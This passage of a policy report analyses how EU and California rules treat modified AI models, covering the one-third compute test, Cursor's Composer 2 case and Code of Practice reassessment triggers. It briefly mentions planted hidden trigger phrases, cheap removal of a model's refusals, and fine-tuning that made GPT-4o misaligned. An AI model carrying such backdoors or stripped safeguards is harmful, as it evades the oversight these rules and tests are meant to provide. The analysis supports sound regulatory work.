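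A short screening set won't show whether a model has become better at a cyberattack that takes many steps, and it would probably not reveal a hidden trigger phrase like the one that Qi and colleagues planted. Screening should therefore add to the triggers based on records, not replace them. A sensible policy would require full tests in the affected area if any of the following were true: the training data came from a sensitive field, the developer trained the model to use new tools, compute passed a high threshold, or the screening set showed a significant change. The pharmaceutical company's model would then need new biology tests because it was trained on lab reports, even though its fine-tuning is far too small to reach any likely compute threshold.

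## EU rules when another company modifies the model

The European Union decides whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider mainly by how much compute the modification used. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider has to document the model and, if it carries systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. Under the Act, a modification can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider.

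The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and intends to follow its own interpretation. It may amend or withdraw the guidelines. Its website still carried the July 2025 version on May 1, 2026, so anyone who applies the figures below should check for a later one.

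### Who made the change

The rule covers downstream modifiers, meaning those who change a model but are neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. If OpenAI hired a contractor to fine-tune one of its models, the change would still count as OpenAI's. The Commission generally treats a provider's own later versions as the same model.

Fine-tuning through an API, a developer's online interface to its model, is harder to classify. The customer chooses the data and pays for the training, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission wants to decide such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. By that standard, a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's service probably isn't the modifier, and OpenAI remains responsible for the fine-tuned model. The pharmaceutical company downloaded gpt-oss-120b and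 controls its own copy, so it is a downstream modifier.

### The one-third test

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, where an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. For AI models, the Commission adds what it calls an "indicative criterion", which is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

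C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. The earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens uses 1/50,000 of the threshold amount. A company would have to train the whole model on about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

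If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't.

The table converts these thresholds into time on Nvidia H100 chips. It assumes the chips run at half their peak speed, as in one of the guidelines' calculations, and cost $2.49 an hour, the price in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*.

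| Original model | Threshold for the modification (FLOP) | H100 hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, known | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 86 million | $214 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, known | 10²⁵ | 5.6 million | $14 million |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | $2.9 million |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $4.7 million |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 19,000 | $47,000 |

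A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model usually faces a much lower threshold than one who does. For an original trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the actual compute is about 46 times the fallback threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in its dataset to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The gap can be wider for models below the systemic-risk line. For an original trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is 3 × 10²⁴, which is 90 times the fallback for models of that size.

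This gives modifiers a good reason to ask the original provider for its compute figure, but the provider may have little reason to share it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that a provider keeps for the authorities covers computational resources. The documentation it must give to companies that build on the model covers such things as architecture, parameters and the type of training data, but the FAQ doesn't list compute. The fallback would matter less if providers also had to disclose compute to these companies.

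### Estimating the compute

Before using a fallback, the modifier has to try to estimate the original's compute. The Commission accepts two common methods. One is the formula C ≈ 6 × N × T, which the guidelines give for ordinary dense models, where every weight is active. The other uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. A thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed, would do about 10²⁴ FLOP. The hardware method is often easier when a modifier is measuring its own training, because the hours are on its cloud bill.

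The compute estimate may be off by up to 30 percent in either direction, and the provider has to record its assumptions. The test compares two such estimates, so their errors can compound. If a company estimates that its modification used 28 percent as much compute as the original model, and both estimates could be wrong by 30 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. That company can't show from compute alone that it is below the threshold.

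An annex to the guidelines defines which compute counts. If the model doesn't carry systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. If it does, or if someone is determining whether it does, the count is cumulative and includes nearly all compute that improved the model's capabilities.

Suppose a company has a model write 100 answers to each question, keeps the best 10 and trains the same model on those. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations and training on one takes about 6 × N, so if the answers are of equal length, generation takes 200 units of compute for every 60 spent on training. If the training equals 10 percent of the original's compute, the total is about 43 percent. The cumulative definition counts the generation of all 100 answers, including the 90 discarded ones. Under that definition, this modification would exceed the one-third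 threshold if the original carried systemic risk, but under the narrower definition it probably wouldn't.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because the Commission doesn't state whether generating the model's attempts "directly" contributes to the updates. An explicit answer would help, since reinforcement learning now makes up much of post-training.

The annex also allows some exclusions from the cumulative total:

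- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating or red-teaming the model
- exploratory research whose only product is what people learned from it
- training the teacher used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning

The exclusion for teacher models leaves a large gap, because a company can train a downloaded model on the outputs of a far more capable one without counting the compute used to train the more capable model. The compute used to generate those outputs does count under the cumulative definition, unless the outputs are publicly accessible. On this wording, a modifier could lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data.

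### What the modifier has to do

A company that modifies a model without becoming a provider has none of the duties the Act places on providers of general-purpose models, although it may have other duties if it sells an AI system. The duties of a company that does become a provider depend mainly on whether the model carries systemic risk.

| Modified model | Duties of the new provider |
|---|---|
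| No systemic risk | Document the modification; have a copyright policy and publish a training summary for the new data; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| No systemic risk, released free under an open-source licence with the required technical information | Copyright policy and training summary for the new data |
| Systemic risk | All the duties in the first row, even for an open model; notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |

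For a model without systemic risk, the new provider can reuse most of the existing documentation. It adds a description of its changes and its new data.

If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties. The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright policy and data summary to the modification, but place no such limit on the risk assessment. The new provider could presumably still use the original's test results where they remain valid, but it would have to justify doing so in its own assessment.

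The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, it may have to do so before training ends. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the estimation method.

The new provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't pose systemic risk. This argument might suit a company that has specialised a model so heavily that most of its abilities declined. The company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as still posing systemic risk, which the provider has to manage.

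These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why the Commission chose a relative threshold

The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original's compute to change the model significantly. Such a modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so it is fairer to make the modifier responsible.

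This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes. OpenAI did so to some extent when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as it could. But how foreseeable a change is depends more on its content than its size. Any developer of an open model can expect someone to remove its refusals. What the model will learn from a laboratory's private data is much harder to foresee, even if the training is short.

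The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model has more weights. With a fixed threshold, a company that modified a large model might become a provider while another that used the same data on a small model would not. The Commission wanted to treat both alike and to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

The formula shows how far this works. If the original has N weights and trained on T tokens, and the modifier trains all the weights on t more, then

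(6 × N × t) / (6 × N × T) = t / T

The number of weights cancels out, as the Commission intended, so the test becomes a comparison of tokens, and the result depends on how much data the original developer used. The guidelines' annex lists two unnamed language models of similar size. One has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the other has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 36 trillion. A modifier would need 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold for the first and 12 trillion for the second. It is hard to see why someone should be allowed to change the second model twice as much before taking on any duties.

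The Commission also does not explain why it set the threshold at a third rather than a tenth or a half. Its guidelines cite no experiments of the kind that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed for setting one.

### Composer 2

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time. Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, appears to have met it by March 2026.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but didn't disclose this at launch and confirmed it only after users found references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model was used to train the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or about nine times the one-third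 threshold.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, gives enough detail for a rough estimate in FLOP. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images, to make K2.5. With 32 billion active weights, this comes to

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and some smaller stages, so the true figure is higher. The threshold based on this estimate is about 1.9 × 10²⁴. If Robinson's share is right, Cursor used about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the two companies together used about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

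Robinson's statement is weaker evidence than a published FLOP total. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is a different quantity. He may also have meant a share of money or chip time. Cursor did its continued pre-training in an 8-bit number format, which allows more operations per hour, while generating attempts for reinforcement learning gets through fewer. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a share of chip time could be higher or lower than the share of FLOP.

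The conclusion about the one-third test doesn't depend on an exact figure, however. If Robinson's share refers to total compute, Cursor would pass the threshold even if only slightly more than a ninth of its own compute counted. The successor model, Composer 2.5, supports the same conclusion. It starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of the total compute to the company's own training. By the estimate above, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all.

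Control of the weights is slightly less clear. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference, under a commercial partnership. But Cursor designed the training and sells the result under its own name, and a partnership with Moonshot doesn't mean that Cursor was acting on Moonshot's behalf. Fireworks seems to be in much the same position as a website that hosts someone else's model, and the Commission doesn't treat such a website as the model's provider.

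Cursor's best argument might be that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, but it is probably too versatile to qualify for this exception. A model falls outside the definition, however much compute went into it, if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The Decoder reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" or write poems. Testing it on tasks other than programming would show how narrow it is. Sanger also described it as trained exclusively on code, but that can apply only to Cursor's part of the training, since Kimi K2.5 had already learned from a wide range of text and images. The Cursor report describes even Cursor's own training data as only mostly code. Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans and search the web.

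If the exception doesn't apply and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor is its provider. Composer 2 would also be presumed to carry systemic risk, because its total training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the annex, that total includes the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, so it includes Moonshot's training. Cursor could argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has called Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model".

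By this estimate, Kimi K2.5 took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Moonshot may never have had to assess its systemic risk under the Act. In that case, Cursor would have no earlier assessment to rely on and would have to do the first one itself.

### Small changes with large effects

The one-third test works well for cases like Composer 2 but badly for modifications that use little compute. Another company could have turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 without becoming a provider. A company could also remove the refusals from a model with systemic risk for a few hundred dollars, using tens of thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

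Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that compute has become a worse guide to capability since the EU drafted the Act. At that time, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now rely more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training. Google has an interest in how the EU regulates large models, but the argument fits the evidence from R1. It also points to a gap in the annex, which leaves out the training of teacher models and reward models.

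The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but kept it because companies can calculate it easily. It is looking into other measures that smaller companies could also use.

### Several modifications in a row

The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. Suppose a company starts with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and modifies it four times, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. Each modification is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they use 1.2 × 10²⁵. The sensible reading is that the company should add them up, as with any compute threshold. Some companies already update their models in small steps. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on users' interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day.

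Adding up the compute used for successive changes works less well when a different company makes each change. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they received, the final version has had 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times the compute of the original. None of the three has exceeded the one-third threshold, so none is a provider under the compute test, and the original model's provider had no part in any of the changes.

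The threshold for systemic risk leaves a similar gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company trains it for a further 1.5 × 10²⁴. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modifier used only 17 percent of the original's compute, so the one-third test doesn't make it a provider, and the original provider's model is still below 10²⁵. It is therefore unclear whether anyone would have to assess the modified model. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could close the gap by treating a modifier as a provider whenever its changes take a model past 10²⁵ FLOP.

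### Merged models

Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes about three operations per weight, or 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If only these operations count, no merge would reach a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Under the annex, however, when a developer combines the weights of several models, the cumulative total includes the compute used to train all of them. Merging two unrelated models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would produce a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be presumed to carry systemic risk although neither parent was. If both parents came from the same original model, adding their totals would count the original's pre-training twice. The Commission doesn't address this, but it would make sense to count the shared compute once.

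It is also unclear whether the compute used to train the second parent counts towards the modification. If it does, merging two unrelated models of similar size easily passes the one-third threshold, so a hobbyist who averages the weights of two downloaded models on a home computer would become a provider. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to spare small developers. If it doesn't count, no merge passes the threshold, even one that produces a much more dangerous model. Anyone who plans to sell a merged model based on a parent with systemic risk should ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, before relying on either reading.

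### Whether a third is a guide or a rule

The European Commission's FAQ sets a firmer rule than the guidelines. According to the FAQ, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Under the guidelines, the company becomes a provider if it changes the model significantly, and using more than a third of the compute only indicates such a change.

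The FAQ and the guidelines differ on whether the company that removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk is a provider. It isn't one under the FAQ, but it could be under the guidelines, because it may have significantly changed the model's systemic risk. They could also differ for a company that trains a model at great length with little effect. That company would be a provider under the FAQ, but under the guidelines it could argue that nothing significant has changed.

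The FAQ also describes the duties too narrowly. One answer says that modifiers need only document their changes and new data, but omits that a provider of a model with systemic risk has to do much more. A company that read only that answer could miss the deadline for notifying the Commission.

The FAQ is probably a good guide to how the Commission will treat ordinary fine-tuning, and the pharmaceutical company can reasonably conclude that it isn't a provider. A company that has deliberately weakened safeguards or added a dangerous capability would be safer relying on the guidelines, because they let the Commission consider factors other than compute. It should keep a record of what it changed, what it tested and why it thought the risk had not changed significantly.

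## EU rules when the original provider changes its own model

Suppose OpenAI, rather than the pharmaceutical company, had trained gpt-oss-120b on the lab reports. The one-third rule for downstream modifiers wouldn't apply, and the European Commission would treat the result as the same model, however much compute the training took. OpenAI would remain responsible for the model as it changed. If the model carried systemic risk, OpenAI would have to keep assessing that risk.

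### One pre-training run, one model

The AI Act expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities. Everything the provider then develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model.

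The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, quantize and merge models as they work, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A provider therefore doesn't need a separate set of documents for every checkpoint, but it has to keep the existing documents up to date. For models with systemic risk, the Commission expects providers to do some assessment continuously and more thorough assessment at regular intervals and before key decisions.

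Compute also adds up over a model's lifecycle. In the earlier example, one company's extra training took another's model from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it was unclear whether anyone had to assess the result. If the original provider does that training itself, it has to notify the Commission that the model has passed the threshold for systemic risk. A provider that persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

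The broad definition may also affect deadlines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. A provider could argue that a version released in 2026 is legally the same model as its 2025 predecessor and so has the same deadline. That would be an odd result for a much more capable version, and a cautious provider wouldn't rely on this argument.

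### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The Commission had considered a stricter rule. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* distinguished between "distinct models" and "model versions". A new large pre-training run always produced a distinct model, but a provider's own modification could also produce one if it used enough compute.

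The threshold for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² FLOP that the draft used to define such models. For the duties on systemic risk, a modification produced a distinct model if it significantly changed that risk, and the AI Office would presume such a change if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both thresholds were fixed, regardless of the original model's size.

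The lower threshold was easy to reach. Training a model with 70 billion weights on about seven billion tokens would have passed it. The training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took very roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 50 times the lower threshold but far below the higher one. DeepSeek would have needed separate documentation and a training data summary for R1, but the AI Office wouldn't have presumed any change in systemic risk. Under the final guidelines, V3 and R1 count as the same model.

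Providers therefore no longer have to compare each of their own modifications with a compute threshold, and they have fewer documents to write. But even in April, the AI Office said that a new version below the thresholds might need a new risk assessment, and it left the details to a code of practice. Dropping the compute threshold probably did little harm to safety, since it would have missed R1's large gain in capability. However, providers now have more discretion, because the code's trigger for a new assessment depends on judgment.

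### What triggers a new assessment

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may use other means to show that it complies with the Act.

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to the trigger Williams and colleagues describe, where a new assessment is due when the original safety argument fails.

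Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples are:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
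- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and inference compute is the computation it uses to answer. A change to either can therefore mean the provider needs a new assessment, even if the model's weights stay the same.

An update requires the full process in Measure 1.2. The provider identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. But it doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This is the closest the rules come to letting an updated model inherit an assessment, and it applies to each part separately. A provider that gives its model a web browser could keep its research on how terrorists might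 try to make a pathogen, but it would need to repeat biology tests that the model had taken without a browser.

The Code of Practice doesn't define "materially", and a provider may not know whether a change is material until it has run tests. Measure 1.2 therefore also requires lighter evaluations, which can be automatic, at trigger points throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider chooses these points, using criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development, and has to justify them in its safety framework. This process is much like the two-stage screening described earlier, and it works only if the automatic tests cover refusals as well as general knowledge.

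Small changes should still count once they add up. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the explanation in the current Model Report still holds, so the comparison is with the version the provider last assessed, not the previous checkpoint. A company that releases a slightly better checkpoint every day can't keep calling each change immaterial if the changes together have undermined its report.

### Time limits

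| Situation | Time limit | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The provider deliberately changes the model and the change requires an update | Full assessment and updated report finished before the change reaches the market | 7.6 |
| The provider finds another reason for an update | A reasonable time | 7.6 |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Updated report at least every six months | 7.6 |
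| The provider has approved an updated report | Access for the AI Office within five business days | 7.7 |
| The AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith, and the provider sends an interim report | Up to 15 business days' delay in sending the full report | 7.7 |

The six-month rule doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month. The 15-day allowance delays only the paperwork, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as requiring the full process before a significant update.

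Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so finishing the assessment before release might mean releasing a material update about a month after training ends. That delay gives providers an incentive to describe changes as immaterial, or to save up several and assess them together.

It is also unclear when a change reaches the market. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how providers often send some users' requests to an updated model to compare it with the current one. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions". It sets a procedure for such tests of high-risk AI systems but seems to set none for general-purpose models. Until the Commission clarifies this, a provider would be safer finishing the assessment before it tries a materially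 changed model on the public.

### Models similar to one already assessed

Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a version might qualify for lighter treatment on biological risks but not on hacking.

The reference model must have completed the full process with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can also serve. The provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models, and must have no other reason to think the risk unacceptable. The new version then has to meet three conditions:

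1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the version to cause the harm in question.
2. The version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and minor gains that add no material risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has increased.

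A version that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5). The provider also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it for monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) or publish a summary of its report (Measure 10.2). If the version qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also stop the six-month updates. The provider still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

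These conditions suit capabilities better than safeguards. The benchmark condition was evidently written for capability tests, since a lower score on a refusal test would be a bad sign. A compressed model could easily meet it and still comply with many more harmful requests. The third condition should catch that, but a provider that hasn't tested refusals may not know of any difference. Published experiments on quantization arguably give the provider reasonable grounds to check. Another weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard.

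### Four versions from one provider

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it in the EU from its own servers. It later releases a version with extra reasoning training, a 4-bit copy of that version and a small distilled model.

| Version | New model? | What the provider has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | All systemic risks, before release |
| Reasoning-trained update | No | Every risk that the training or the longer reasoning could affect, before release |
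| 4-bit copy | No | Refusals and other safeguards, with a brief check of capabilities; the full process if the change is material |
| Small distilled model that starts from the original's weights | No | Whether it is similarly safe for each risk; a fuller assessment of any risk for which it isn't |

The company also needs a safety framework for the original model. Measure 1.1 requires the company to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

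The reasoning-trained update almost certainly needs the full process, even if the extra training used only a few percent of the original compute. It involves further post-training and more inference compute, two of the examples in Measure 7.6, and R1 shows how large the gains can be. The company should repeat its tests for deception and refusals, and its capability tests with the model allowed to reason at length. It can probably keep its research on possible attackers and its description of how it protects the weights from theft.

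The 4-bit copy can rely on most of the update's capability results. If the copy still refuses as reliably as the update and the company runs it behind the same filters, the company may only need to describe it in its next Model Report, as Measure 7.1 requires for each version on the market. If the copy refuses less reliably and the risk judgment depended on those refusals, the company has to complete the full process before releasing it. The company also has to do this if it lets people download the compressed weights, because they could then remove the filters and fine-tune the model. A cheap copy may also attract the most users, and the Code's definition of "model" specifically includes widely used versions in the risk assessment.

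The company makes the distilled model by pruning a copy of the original to 8 billion weights and then training it on the original's outputs. Because it comes from the same pre-training run, it counts as part of a model with systemic risk despite its size. It will probably score lower than the original on most of the dangerous capabilities and could qualify as similarly safe. The company should still test the distilled model's refusals and general behaviour.

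### A student with its own pre-training run

The answer may change if the company instead starts with random weights and trains the student on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This looks like a separate large pre-training run, so the student would be a new model with its own lifecycle.

The company would also have fewer duties, because the student's compute includes generating private training data but not training the teacher. If a teacher with 100 billion active weights generated one trillion of the tokens, that would add only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The total of 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP is less than a tenth of the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The company would have to document the student but probably not assess its systemic risk, even if it behaved just like the pruned version. A provider could thus reduce its duties by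 making the same small model with a method that uses more compute.

Treating the student as a new model is probably the better reading, because the final guidelines still start each lifecycle with a large pre-training run. The April draft was clearer, as it treated every model from another large pre-training run as distinct, but the final guidelines don't repeat that sentence. The argument against this reading is that the European Commission names distillation as a reason for defining "model" broadly, and a student that learns from its teacher's outputs is in some sense a product of the teacher's pre-training.

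The student could still come under the stricter rules if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. Neither is likely for a small model that is dangerous in only one field, but a careful provider would assess it anyway. The Code of Practice allows one Model Report for several models when the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others, which fits a teacher and its student well.

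It is similarly unclear whether continued pre-training, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, produces a new model. The later run built on K2's, which suggests a single model, but it was about as large and added general capabilities. The compute total includes the earlier run either way, so the answer mainly affects whether Moonshot can update K2's documents or has to write new ones.

### Planned changes to high-risk AI systems

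The AI Act treats planned changes more leniently in its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or medical care. Each system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

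EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. The National Law Review reported in July that the amending law had entered into force.

CERRE illustrates the test with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. Retraining the tool on the past year's applications could be a planned change, even if its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Using it to decide on promotions, with new data and video analysis, would probably be a substantial modification. Replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version may also be one, depending largely on whether the vendor planned for it. A developer's update can therefore make a customer's hiring tool a new system even if the developer's own model is legally unchanged.

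Much then depends on how broadly the provider writes its initial assessment, and a plan for one system may overlook its effects on others. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates the risk of surgery, and the vendor recalibrates it as planned. A separate system uses those estimates to decide when to warn staff about a patient, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would add to providers' work, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series.

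### Why advance approval is difficult for general-purpose models

This approach relies on a defined purpose and an assessed starting point. For example, the provider of a hiring tool can decide in advance how much the tool's accuracy may vary between groups of applicants. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition of substantial modification doesn't carry over to them directly.

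Pacchiardi and colleagues considered borrowing the idea of planned changes. A provider might show before release that fine-tuning up to a certain amount could not push the model's behaviour beyond a safe limit. This is difficult because, in deep learning, nobody can generally work out in advance how new data will change a model's behaviour. They say this applies to fine-tuning and to most methods of editing or removing knowledge.

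The experiments on emergent misalignment show why the amount of data isn't enough. Let d(D) be the change in behaviour after training on a dataset D. A guarantee for any dataset of up to n examples has to allow for

max d(D), over all D with at most n examples

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers made it misaligned, but training it on 6,000 correct ones did not, so a limit for n = 6,000 would be almost useless for assessing a provider who used correct ones. Restricting the type of data would help, but the provider would then need a reliable way to recognise bad data before training.

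Publishing tests and minimum results for new versions, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem because a provider can plan tests more easily than it can predict their results. But no fixed list of tests would cover every use of a general-purpose model, so the provider would also need some open-ended testing.

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code of Practice, providers should describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment. Even if post-training was planned, the provider still has to assess the resulting model before release if its capabilities have materially changed. A provider whose original model was well within the safety margin will need fewer full assessments, because a small gain is less likely to undermine its report.

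## California's covered model derivatives and the state laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have kept the developer of a very large model responsible for most versions that other people made from it. The exception would have been a version trained so much further that it counted as a new model. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, covers modified models in much less detail.

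### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model could meet this definition in either of two ways:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

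The developer would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

A copy that didn't count as a new covered model could still be a "covered model derivative". The bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
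- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

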